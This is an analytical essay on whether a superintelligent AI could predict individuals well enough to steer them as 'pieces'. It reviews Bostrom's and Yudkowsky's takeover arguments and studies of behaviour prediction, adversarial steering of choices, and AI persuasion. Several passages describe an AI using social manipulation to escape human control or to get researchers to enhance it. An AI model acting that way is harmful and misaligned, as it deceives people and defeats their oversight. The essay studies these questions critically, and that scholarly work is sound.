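# Whether a superintelligent AI could know people well enough to use them as pieces, and whether it could love them

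## The argument that people would be pieces rather than players

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind far more capable than the best humans in every field, including understanding people. Some writers call it "hyperintelligent AI". Nobody has built one, though several companies now name it as their goal. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts use the term for AI that surpasses the brightest human minds across all domains, and sometimes for AI that surpasses humanity's combined intelligence.

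Most of the debate about such a mind concerns power: who would control it, and whether anyone could. A narrower argument concerns the kind of relationship it could have with people, and it borrows its picture from chess. A chess player does not bargain with her knight or wonder what it thinks of her. She knows how it moves and plans accordingly. If a superintelligence knew how each person would respond to anything it might do, it could plan with people in the same manner, and that would settle what people could be to it. In steps:

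1. A superintelligence would surpass humans at understanding humans.
2. Understanding of that quality would give it each person's response function, the rule that gives what the person would do, or how likely each action is, in each situation the planner could create.
3. A planner that has the response function can choose its actions by their effects through people.
4. Anyone through whom it plans in this way is a piece.
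5. A mind cannot have a relationship of mutual regard, or love, with its pieces.

Psychology and computer science bear on the first three steps, while the last is a claim in moral philosophy that no experiment could settle. Someone could accept the first four steps and still hold that a mind can love its pieces, or accept step 5 and doubt that anyone has a response function that could be learned.

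### Players, pieces and response functions

A player is an agent who also reasons about the planner, so the planner must treat the agent's choices as responses to the planner's own. A piece is an agent whose behaviour the planner can treat as a known function of what the planner does. Both words describe a relation, so the same woman can be a player to her business rival and a piece to someone who knows her much better. A piece can be intelligent, and its behaviour need not be fully predictable, since the function may give only the probability of each response.

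A chess player's choice of moves is a small example of such a function. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025), a fictional dialogue by a writer who has long warned about superintelligence, a character describes a chess player as a function from every possible board position to the probability that his brain will make each legal move, with the probabilities shifting according to how well he slept. The response function in step 2 replaces board positions with situations in life, and legal moves with anything a person might do. This is a very large change, because the rules of chess determine which moves are legal, while nobody has a list of everything a person might do next.

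### How a game becomes a decision problem

Suppose a planner chooses an action *a* and a person chooses an action *b*. Let *u*(*a*, *b*) be how good the outcome is for the planner and *v*(*a*, *b*) how good it is for the person. In a game, each side's best action depends on the other's, so each has to think about what the other is thinking. Game theorists typically look for an equilibrium, a pair of actions in which each is the best response to the other.

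Now give the planner the person's response function, *h*. If the response to each action is certain, the planner looks for the *a* that makes *u*(*a*, *h*(*a*)) as large as possible. If the response is only probable, with *h*(*b* | *a*) as the chance of *b* after *a*, the planner looks for the *a* with the highest expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ *h*(*b* | *a*) × *u*(*a*, *b*), summed over every *b* the person might do.

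The only choice left in the problem is the planner's, and the person's own utility *v* no longer appears. Her wants still matter in a way, because they helped to make *h* what it is, but the planner doesn't need to consider them separately. Her role in the formula is now like that of the weather for a farmer deciding when to cut hay.

Ruth is selling a second-hand bicycle, and Tom has come to see it. If he doesn't buy it, a dealer will give her $40. Ordinarily they would haggle, with Tom wondering how low she would go and Ruth wondering how badly he wants it. But suppose Ruth knows Tom's response function and that a ride around the block would make him keener to buy.

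| What Ruth does | Chance that Tom buys | Ruth's expected takings |
|---|---|---|
| Asks $100 | 90% | $94 |
| Asks $140 | 60% | $100 |
| Asks $180 | 20% | $68 |
| Offers a ride, then asks $140 | 85% | $125 |
| Offers a ride, then asks $180 | 40% | $96 |

The second row, for instance, is 0.6 × $140 plus 0.4 × $40. Ruth offers the ride and asks $140, a choice she has made by arithmetic instead of haggling. Tom may well suspect that the ride is a salesman's trick, but Ruth does not have to address his suspicion, because the 85% already accounts for it. His reasoning about her is what made him a player, and she can now treat it as one more fact about how he behaves. Offering the ride is a simple case of steering, which means choosing what a person sees, hears or is offered so that they do what the planner wants.

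The formula combines a belief about what Tom will do with a ranking of outcomes. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares base their account of intelligence on the same division in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They appeal to a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. As they paraphrase it, anything that pursues some outcomes over others is either inefficient or well described by a set of probabilistic beliefs and a utility function. A better *h* improves the beliefs but doesn't determine the utility function, so a Ruth who wanted Tom to get the bicycle at a low price could use the same table to find out how.

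### Who has made the claim

The sixth chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes the "superpowers" that would matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, lists among them strategizing, which would help the AI reach distant goals and overcome opposition, and social manipulation, which would help it escape human control. Bostrom thinks an AI that is good at AI research could build the social skills it lacks at first. A blog's summary of the chapter, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies - Chapter 6* (2020), quotes him as counting empathy and political acumen among the abilities it could develop as needed.

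This gives step 1 and much of step 3. In the *Superintelligence 8* discussion, one member of the reading group pointed out that an AI skilled enough at social manipulation could get human AI researchers to help it become more intelligent. The researchers would then be a stage in the plan, much as the test ride is a stage in Ruth's. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, a reconstruction hosted by the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, states the general premise more bluntly, as the means to bring "any resources on earth, including humans" under control.

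Critics dispute different steps of the argument. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, questions step 3. He objects to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay on whether intelligence has limits, identifies one in predicting the behaviour of the human brain, which casts doubt on step 2.

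Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight on the size of the gap in intelligence. In *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, they write that to regard something as much smarter than you is to allow that it may see whatever flaws you see in its plan, and that its best move may be stronger than the strongest one you have found. They define intelligence as prediction and steering, so a more intelligent mind is by definition better at one or both. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, an article in the magazine Reason, objects that this definition conflates two abilities, since Google Maps can predict commute times but can't clear the traffic. The objection is a little unfair to Yudkowsky and Soares, who spend most of their supplement on how prediction and steering differ. But the distinction does matter to the argument, because step 2 is about predicting people and step 3 is about being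 in a position to steer them.

People can easily treat the steps as one. Vincent Ginis, a professor at the Belgian university VUB, wrote in the newspaper De Standaard in 2026 that every improvement in language and reasoning makes AI better at "understanding, modelling and influencing people". These correspond quite closely to steps 1, 2 and 3. He supports the claim with experiments in which language models changed people's minds, but these are more direct evidence of influence than of understanding.

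### Mr. Humman's game

The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect, which Yudkowsky published in November 2025, is about how badly people judge how much better others are than they are. Mr. Humman believes he is in the top tier of his town's chess club and that nobody in that tier is really better than anyone else in it. He gives himself a 40% chance against Mr. Assi, a visiting International Master. Tessa, who argues with him in the grocery, points out that he would need a rating of about 2330 for those odds, which he does not have. Assi beats him while playing two other games and editing an essay. Humman partly blames luck, then proposes that the two play as a team so that each can cover the other's weaknesses.

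Humman argues in his defence that chess skill is complicated and that different players are good at different things. Tessa agrees, but denies that this helps him. If one compared the moves two players would make in each position, she says, the stronger player would have the better move in perhaps nine positions out of ten, so one player can be much worse than another even though chess skill is complicated. Assi has weaknesses, but that does not mean Humman could find them. When the talk turns to AI, Humman repeats his chess arguments almost word for word to argue that nothing could be smarter than a human. Tessa replies that the same arguments would imply that a human is no smarter than a squirrel.

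The tale works as a warning against one kind of complacency, and it lends some support to step 1, because someone who cannot imagine how another mind could be better at something has not shown that it isn't. However, Yudkowsky invented Humman to be wrong, and several readers complained in the comments that he was too foolish to represent any serious opponent. The bigger problem with using the tale in this argument is that Assi does not win by knowing Humman.

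He doesn't need to. One commenter notes that chess is a finite game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and that such games have a strategy no opponent can exploit. Another commenter imagines two programs that never give away a theoretically won or drawn position. The first picks safe moves that humans tend to answer with a blunder. The second offers a draw whenever the position is theoretically drawn, and otherwise steers towards positions with few chances to go wrong. If perfect play in chess leads to a draw, the first program beats humans every time and the second draws with them every time. Both have the same knowledge of chess, but only the first uses *h*, so only the first illustrates step 2.

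Yudkowsky has Assi acknowledge the same boundary. Assi says, "I cannot read your mind, of course," and then diagnoses Humman's play based on where players of that level commonly get stuck. He also tells Humman that the possibilities of chess "are not as wide as the Earth", and that outside chess Humman surely knows many things that Assi does not.

Assi handles Humman as step 3 describes only once. Asked for a compliment, he guesses what sort of mind he is talking to and "the sort of vulnerability it might have to particular sequences of words", then offers faint praise, and Humman beams. This fits Yudkowsky's picture of a mind that knows what to say to move another. But a minute later Humman surprises Assi by proposing that they team up, and by evening Humman is in the grocery raging about Assi's arrogance. Assi can see fifteen moves ahead on the board, but he foresaw only about one move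 in the conversation. The tale's ending does not support the argument either. Two robots the size of mosquitoes kill Humman and Tessa while they are arguing, and whatever sent the robots did not need to use people as pieces.

### Ambiguities in the steps

"Understanding" in step 1 can mean forecasting what someone will do or grasping how things look from their point of view. Ruth's table is the first kind, predictive understanding. She might have compiled it without any idea why Tom distrusts a first offer. Yudkowsky and Soares mean something close to this when they talk about prediction, and they score a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If Ruth says 85% and Tom buys, she scores ln 0.85, or about −0.16; if he walks away, she scores ln 0.15, or about −1.90. Anything that forecasts can score well, and one of their examples is the stock market, which has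 no point of view and doesn't share anyone else's. Bostrom's word "empathy" could mean either kind of understanding, and he warns in the same chapter against picturing a superintelligence in human terms. Steps 2 and 3 need only predictive understanding. Whether step 5 still holds if the mind also grasps the other person's point of view is a separate question.

A planner could move a whole population quite reliably while knowing almost nothing about any named member of it, but Step 2 is about each person's response function. Franke and van Rooij (2015), in *Strategies of Persuasion*, distinguish the problem of a single manipulator facing a single decision maker from the social problem of whom to influence in a group. The 60% in Ruth's table might be a fact about Tom, or it might mean that sixty in a hundred buyers accept at that price. Her arithmetic is the same either way, and a dealer with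 a hundred bicycles would do very well with the second kind of knowledge. Assi relies on this kind of knowledge when he diagnoses Humman from Humman's level of play.

The last ambiguity is whether the AI could use people as pieces or whether it would. The Karlsruhe reconstruction separates the two, with one premise about the power to bring humans under control and another stating the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Yudkowsky and Soares write, "Accuracy converges; steering does not." Tessa makes the point about nations, saying that a country strong enough to profit by taking its neighbours' land will leave them alone only if it cares about people and not only about wealth. Assi makes it through his play against Humman, whom he could have beaten early, but he played mostly in defence to give the weaker player longer to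 learn something.

The steps themselves are ambiguous about what makes someone a piece. By definition, a piece is someone whose behaviour a planner *can* treat as a known function, so knowledge alone is enough to make a person one. Step 4, however, is about people through whom the planner actually plans. A superintelligence that knew everyone's response function but declined to use it would have pieces only in the first sense. Step 5 is a much stronger claim in that sense, because it would mean that merely knowing a person that well rules out regard for them.

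## How well machines predict and steer people today

Steps 2 and 3 of the argument are about prediction and steering, both of which researchers have measured in current AI systems. Some studies compare a model's forecasts with the behaviour of a group, and others with the behaviour of one person.

### Groups and individuals

Suppose a hundred people come to look at bicycles like Ruth's, and sixty of them will buy at the asking price. Ana gives every visitor a 60% chance of buying. Ben has noticed that half of the visitors are keen, so he gives those fifty a 90% chance and the other fifty a 30% chance. Cleo knows exactly which sixty will buy. All three correctly predict that the dealer will sell sixty bicycles.

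The difference appears only when someone compares each forecast with what that visitor did. On the logarithmic score that Yudkowsky and Soares use, Ana averages −0.67 per visitor, Ben −0.47 and Cleo 0. Cleo's knowledge becomes useful once the dealer can make each visitor a different offer, and step 2 requires knowledge like hers.

### Centaur, a model of human choices

Centaur is probably the broadest model of human choice so far. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as plain text, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to predict each choice from everything that came before it in the session. In many of these experiments, people chose repeatedly between options that paid out at different rates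 and had to learn which was better.

Binz and colleagues kept a tenth of the participants out of the training data and tested Centaur on them. On the same logarithmic score, with the minus sign dropped, its average error was 0.44. Llama without that training scored 0.58, and the specialised models that psychologists had built for particular tasks scored 0.56. In terms of probabilities, Centaur typically gave about 64% to the choice the person made, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. Centaur did better than the specialised models in all but one experiment. This is impressive for a single model, but most of the uncertainty about a person's next choice remains.

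The comparison was also a little uneven. Binz and colleagues fitted each specialised model with one set of parameters for everybody, while Centaur had the participant's whole session in its prompt and could pick up whether the player was cautious or restless. Some of its advantage may therefore come from adapting to individuals, but only on the basis of their choices in one sitting. The training data mostly lack information on age, personality or income, and Binz and colleagues list individual differences among the gaps in their dataset.

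Researchers let Centaur play whole sessions by itself. In one task its average score was 54.1, compared with 52.8 for people, and in another its simulated players showed the same mixture of learning styles as the human players. These results show how closely Centaur matches people as a group, since no simulated player represented a particular person.

Critics have questioned what Centaur learned. According to the website Neuroscience News, researchers at Zhejiang University replaced the description of a task with the instruction to choose option A. Centaur kept giving the answers that fitted the original question, which suggests that it relied on patterns in the answers and made little use of the task description. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises a similar suspicion, that hidden regularities in the training data explain some of the model's success. On the other hand, Binz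 and colleagues found that Centaur still predicted people well when an experiment about spaceships became one about magic carpets, a story that its training data did not contain, though the task stayed much the same. A response function has to change its answer when the situation calls for it, and the Zhejiang test suggests that Centaur sometimes does not.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found that Centaur predicted people's next choices well, but when it generated behaviour without a human's earlier choices to work from, the result differed systematically from what people do. A planner who wants to know how someone would act in a situation that has not arisen yet also has no earlier choices from that situation to work from.

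The model may still be useful for learning about people in general. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents designed experiments and Centaur supplied 25 artificial participants for each. Theories built on the artificial data could generalise to ten experiments with real people. These theories predicted how often people would choose each option in a pair, which is the kind of knowledge Ana has.

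### Digital twins

A more direct test of step 2 would give a model a lot of information about one person and then have it predict what that person will say. Researchers call such a model a digital twin. The largest public dataset for building them is *Twin-2K-500* (2025), for which 2,058 Americans each answered some 500 questions on their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences, taking 2.4 hours on average.

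In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. The researchers put each person's earlier answers into a prompt for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, and asked it the same new questions. They also tried prompts with less information.

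| What the forecast was based on | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no language model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Language model, nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Language model, 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Language model, over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.833. Random answers already reach 0.629, so the absolute numbers look better than they are. The hours of questions improved accuracy by 0.014 over a prompt with no personal information, and by 0.002 over one with fourteen demographic facts, a difference that could easily be chance.

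Unlike accuracy, the correlation measures whether people with higher answers also have twins with higher answers. The extra information did improve it. But a correlation of 0.2 corresponds to about 4% of the variation between people, and Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence. They also show how the correlation can rise while accuracy stays the same. If two people rate their lack of control at 2 and 4, and their twins' answers are 3 and 5, the order is right but each answer is off by a point.

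The twins' answers varied less than the human answers in 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answers were closer to those the same language model gave with no personal information than to those of the person it was imitating. The twins were not especially good at predicting group averages either. Their average answer missed the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, roughly the error expected from averaging the answers of ten people.

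Earlier studies of digital twins had reported much higher figures. One of them, which Peng and colleagues discuss, built twins of over 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. The twins predicted people's answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers later. The study also found a much higher correlation, but it correlated answers across questions for each person, whereas Peng and colleagues correlated them across people for each question. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) distinguishes these two measures, and the difference matters for the argument about pieces. Nearly everyone likes a refund more than a parking fine. A model that predicts this preference will match Tom's pattern of likes and dislikes quite well, and his neighbour's just as well, without any information that distinguishes them.

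The twins still performed poorly with newer language models. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 trained on the survey data, and the highest correlation from any setup was 0.232. Twins built on Centaur did worse than those built on GPT. Still, *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) gives two reasons to be cautious about such numbers. People's own answers are noisy, which limits how well any twin could match them, and low correlations for existing twins do not set an upper limit for every possible design.

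### Predicting how a life goes

Life outcomes matter more than survey answers, and the best-known test of predicting them is the Fragile Families Challenge, which the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues published in 2020, before the current language models. They gave 160 research teams data on some 4,000 American families, with almost 13,000 variables covering each child's life from birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including school grades and eviction. The best entries explained about a fifth of the variation in grades and material hardship among families whose outcomes the teams had not seen, and about a twentieth of the variation in the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did nearly as well.

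Ian Lundberg and colleagues later interviewed forty of the families to find out why their outcomes were hard to predict. In a 2024 paper, they concluded that unpredictability should be expected in many such tasks, even with complex algorithms and large datasets. Whether a better mind could overcome it is a question about the limits of prediction in principle. The Challenge is still a useful measure of what anyone can do today, because it tested predictions of events in people's lives rather than answers on a scale.

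### Steering people through rewards

A planner can sometimes steer a person without knowing them well. In 2020, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan showed in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* how an algorithm could learn to do this from scratch.

They started with recordings of people doing a simple task and trained a neural network to imitate them. Given a person's choices so far and the results, the network gave the probability of each possible next choice. This was a response function in the sense of step 2, for one very narrow situation. Next they trained a second network, the adversary, to choose what the player would see or receive next so as to bring about the behaviour the researchers wanted. It practised against the imitation network, which could play any number of games. Finally they tested the adversary on new participants. The imitation network now kept a running summary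 of what the real person did, instead of making choices itself, and the adversary used that summary to pick its next move.

In the first of three tasks, people chose repeatedly between two options, and the adversary decided when each option would pay. Although it had to give both options the same number of rewards, people chose the one it was promoting about 70% of the time. In the second, people had to press a button for one symbol and hold back for another, and the adversary ordered the symbols so that people made almost a quarter more mistakes. In the third, a trust game, a participant invested money with the adversary, the money grew, and the adversary decided how much to return. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one version to earn as much as possible and another to even out the two players' earnings. Both succeeded, much as Ruth could have used her table to get Tom a bargain.

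The method follows the formula in the previous section almost literally, using a learned *h* and choosing *a* by its expected effect. But the adversary had learned from other people's choices, and its only data on the current participant came from a few minutes of play.

*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) announced a competition on the same kind of two-option task. Teams submitted ways to allocate 50 one-cent rewards, 25 to each side, over 100 choices, and tried to make people prefer the side the organisers had picked. Some entries fixed the schedule in advance, and others adjusted it as the participant played. The organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people.

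Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, report that their algorithm, which used no neural network or quantitative model of learning, got the strongest result of all. They had guessed that people are drawn to regularity, so the algorithm paid out on the target side in an easy-to-follow pattern, with gaps that slowly grew longer. The pattern stopped if the participant tried the other side and started again only when they came back. Most rewards on the other side appeared when the participant was unlikely to choose it. Participants chose the target side 69.8% of the time. Those who heavily favored one side earned 24.6 cents on average, while those who divided their choices evenly earned 28.

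In *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025) draw a different lesson from the competition, concluding that quantitative models of choice were the most successful way of shaping behaviour. That is hard to reconcile with the win by an algorithm built on a hunch. Their conclusion may rest on the schedules fixed in advance, since the pattern algorithm competed only among the entries that adjusted to the player.

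A rule that fits in a paragraph reached about the same 70% as an adversary trained against a neural network that imitated human players. The two experiments used different participants, so the match may be partly luck. But it suggests that this kind of steering can work using one true generalisation about people and a record of what the person has just done.

### Persuasion by conversation

Conversation is closer to ordinary life than a two-option game, and there is much more evidence on it. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The strongest models moved ratings about 9 to 12 points more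 than in a group that had no persuasive conversation.

The researchers tested in three ways whether personalisation contributed to this effect. They put the person's starting opinion and reasons into the prompt, trained models on conversations along with this information and nine facts about each person, and trained a separate model to select replies using all of it. Together these methods added 0.43 points on average, and none added more than 1 point in any experiment.

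Other factors, including the models' instructions, mattered more. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to use moral reframing or "deep canvassing", in which the persuader draws out a person's own experiences, did worse than those told simply to persuade. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

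One part of the study is very close to step 3. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a model to predict, from the conversation so far, how much a reply would change the person's mind. At every turn, it scored a dozen or more possible replies and picked the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points for open models and about 0.6 for the commercial ones. For the strongest models, the method added less than a good general instruction did.

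It was still unclear whether these models were better than skilled humans. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 conversations. The humans included ordinary online workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had paid time for research and could win up to £1,000. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and AI shifted them by about 4.6 points more.

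The researchers then brought back 43 of the debaters and let them train for eight hours against the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could see which of their old conversations had worked and what the AI would have written in their place. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and answered in under a second, while a debater wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, its lead over these debaters fell to zero, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

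The number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasion between the 13 groups and conditions compared. The number of accurate claims explained less, and people could barely tell when their partner was making things up. This does not prove that claims do the persuading, because 13 is a small sample and many other things tend to vary with the number of claims. But together with the handicap, it is fairly strong evidence that the AI's advantage lay in volume.

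AI also raised more money than human canvassers. After a conversation about Save the Children, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers worked for a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over a control conversation, while AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of this had worn off when the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026. In the political experiments, after five to ten months, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on donations when participants got a new chance to donate about four and a half months later.

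### Does the power come from knowing the person?

AI's advantage in persuasion doesn't seem to come mostly from understanding each person better. The debaters and the models were talking to strangers, and the models' general instruction was to supply information. If the advantage came from understanding, one would expect at least some of it to remain when the AI had to write as briefly and slowly as a human, but none remained against the best human persuaders in the study.

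Hackenburg and colleagues suggest several reasons why more claims might persuade, and one of them is especially relevant here. A larger number of arguments makes it more likely that a person meets the argument they happen to be receptive to. Imagine, with invented numbers, that each claim has a 5% chance of being the one that gets through to Tom. With *n* independent claims, the chance that at least one does is

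1 − 0.95^*n*,

which is 46% for 12 claims and 85% for 37. A persuader who knew Tom well enough could have picked the right claim at the start. One who doesn't know him can get most of the way there by trying many, like a burglar with a large ring of keys. From outside the two are hard to tell apart, and Tom might well come away feeling that the second one understood him. People in the study did in fact rate the AI lower on making them feel understood when it had to write less.

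Some evidence points the other way. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with a model was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. In conversation, a model can tailor its reply to the objection a person has just raised, which demographic facts alone would not let it do. But a conversation also has room for many more claims than a short message, and the comparison does not show how much each difference contributes.

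The weak effect of personalisation also fits the results on digital twins. If 500 answers from a person hardly improve a language model's forecast of what they will say, nine facts and a paragraph of reasons can't be expected to help it much in changing their mind. The finding about personalisation therefore applies to what today's models can do with personal information, and leaves open whether someone who really understood Tom would have an advantage. The common experience of asking an old friend for a favour gives some reason to think they would.

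### From a few options to a life

Even the two-option task has an enormous number of possible histories. Each round can end in four ways, with either option chosen and a reward or none, so 100 rounds allow up to 4^100 histories, about 10^60. Experimenters can observe only a tiny fraction of them. The networks still work because the rounds are so similar that what worked in one history is a good guide to the next. The number of possible situations in life is therefore not enough to explain why laboratory results fail to carry over.

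Few decisions in life are as alike as the rounds of a laboratory experiment. A person does not choose a spouse a hundred times, and the planner cannot watch sixty thousand other people make the same choice under the same conditions. In the laboratory, the planner also controls everything that matters, from the screen to when each cent appears. The participant has little reason to resist, because little is at stake, and has no friends at hand to consult.

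Attempts to steer people outside such tasks have a poor record. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of nudges, which are small changes in how choices are presented. The average effect was 0.04 standard deviations after correcting for journals' tendency to publish successes. Their own algorithm achieved 1.16 in the competition. The two figures concern very different kinds of behaviour, so their ratio should not be taken literally, but the gap is a reason to doubt that a large effect in an on-screen task implies a large effect on someone's life.

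The persuasion studies are less artificial, since the opinions and some of the money were real, but they relied on paid volunteers who typically gave the persuader their attention for around ten minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that such conversations are hard to arrange outside a study, and that a persuasive AI still has to reach the people it wants to persuade. They also don't know whether the effects of many conversations would accumulate. If a person talks to the same system every day, the decay they measured after a single conversation may be a poor guide to the outcome.

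### What follows for a mind that does not exist

Results like these can show that machines are able to do something, but failures are much weaker evidence that a task is beyond them. In 2021 an AI debating system could not match professional debaters. Within five years, an AI system had outdone world-champion debaters at changing people's minds in text. The poor performance of digital twins is likewise weak evidence of a lasting limit.

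Extending today's trends is not a much better way to predict how persuasive a superintelligent AI could be. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with 1.6 points more persuasion. At that rate, gaining another 30 points would take about 19 more tenfold increases, which is absurd. Yet two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in how OpenAI trained them after their initial training were 3.5 points apart. A prediction based on language models from one period could be too high or too low for a mind that uses different methods.

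In the argument, a superintelligence first learns each person's response function and then uses it to steer them. Today's systems steer people largely without that knowledge. They rely on general facts about people, on quick reactions to what someone has just done, and on saying a lot. A superintelligence might therefore gain considerable power over people before it knew any of them well, and that power would not be evidence that it had reached step 2.

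To support step 2, a model's forecasts of one person would have to keep diverging from its forecasts for others of the same age, income and politics as it received more information about that person. In experiments by Peng and colleagues, going from fourteen demographic facts to more than five hundred answers raised the correlation from 0.145 to 0.197.

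## Limits on predicting a person, and control without prediction

How well anyone could predict a person depends partly on whether anything about people is unknowable to every possible mind. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined a mind that knew all the forces in nature and the position of everything in the universe at one moment, and that could carry out any calculation. Laplace wrote that nothing would be uncertain to this mind, and that it would see the future as clearly as the past. Later writers named it Laplace's demon.

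Laplace was illustrating determinism, the view that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. The world could be deterministic without anyone being able to predict it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* compares people in a deterministic world to marionettes, and adds that the strings would alarm us even if no demon could predict what we will do. Someone who fears becoming a piece has nearly the opposite worry, because a planner has to find the causes of a person's behavior before it can use them.

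### Missing data

Laplace's demon seems to look at the universe from outside. The philosophers Rummens and Cuypers distinguish such an observer from a predictor that is part of the physical world. Any superintelligence would be the second kind, and would have sensors in only some places.

Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, argues that a predictor inside the world could never know enough to be certain, even if determinism is true. However many facts about the past the predictor has listed, Newton's physics always allows for another body whose pull would change what happens next. The list therefore settles the future only if nothing is missing from it, and further searching can't establish that. Relativity makes the problem worse, because what Tom does at noon tomorrow could depend on something so far away that its light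 has not reached the predictor yet but will reach Tom by noon.

This rules out certainty, but predictions can still be accurate. Astronomers can't prove that no undiscovered star is heading this way, yet they predict eclipses very accurately. In a forecast of Tom, the important gaps in knowledge are about things much closer to him, such as a letter from his sister or the strength of the connections between his neurons.

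Better instruments could fill many of those gaps. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, points out that one can answer any practical objection to copying a brain by imagining a suitable technology, such as tiny robots that scan it from the inside. He argues that only the laws of physics could provide an obstacle that holds against every possible technology. Physical law is the right standard for what no mind could ever do. But a real superintelligence would have only certain instruments and limited time, so ordinary gaps in its knowledge might protect Tom for years.

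### Sensitivity to small differences

Many physical systems are chaotic, which means that small initial differences grow rapidly. If an error doubles every day, measuring a thousand times more accurately keeps a forecast useful for only ten more days, because 2^10 is about 1,000. Measuring a million times more accurately adds twenty days, so even superhuman instruments would extend such forecasts slowly. Nobody knows how fast small differences grow in a human life, though most people can name a small event, such as a missed train or a chance introduction, that changed theirs.

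However, step 2 allows the response function to consist of probabilities, which may be much less sensitive to small changes than single events are. Aaronson imagines a supercomputer that has measured the whole atmosphere as precisely as physics allows and gives a 23% chance of a thunderstorm in Shanghai on some date next year. An extra butterfly could cause or prevent the storm, but it would hardly change the 23%, which already averages over a huge number of possible histories.

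Aaronson thinks brains may differ from weather, where a butterfly doesn't change how often it rains. A neuron fires if its incoming signals exceed a threshold, so a tiny change in a neuron close to the threshold might alter the probabilities themselves. The effects could also last, since one very bad decision can change the rest of a person's life. He claims only that this is plausible. Even if he is right, a planner can compensate by forecasting a shorter stretch of time and then looking again.

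### Physical indeterminism

According to quantum mechanics, the laws of physics give only the probabilities of some events. Aaronson considers this indeterminism about as well established as evolution. Ordinary quantum randomness would give Tom little protection from prediction, though. Nobody can say when a particular radioactive atom will decay, but physicists can calculate the odds and predict what fraction of a large sample will be left after an hour. If Tom's choices were random in that way, he would still have a response function, which would give the exact odds of each choice.

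Aaronson is interested in a stronger kind of unpredictability, which economists call Knightian uncertainty after Frank Knight and which nobody can reliably express as a probability. Reasonable people can agree on the chance that the last digit of the Dow Jones average will be even three weeks from now, but not on the chance that humans will contact an extraterrestrial civilisation within 500 years. If even the best predictor that physics permits couldn't reliably assign probabilities to some human choices, those choices would have no response function, and step 2 would fail for them.

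The uncertainty might come from physics, because the no-cloning theorem states that no physical process can copy an unknown quantum state. Measuring the system first does not help, because a measurement reveals only part of the state and destroys the rest. Aaronson supposes that some quantum states, which he calls freebits, have survived from the beginning of the universe without leaving any trace that a predictor could have measured. If a freebit affected whether a channel in the wall of a neuron opened, and the neuron was close to its firing threshold, the effect could spread through the brain until it changed a decision. A predictor could neither copy the freebit in advance nor trace it to a process with known odds.

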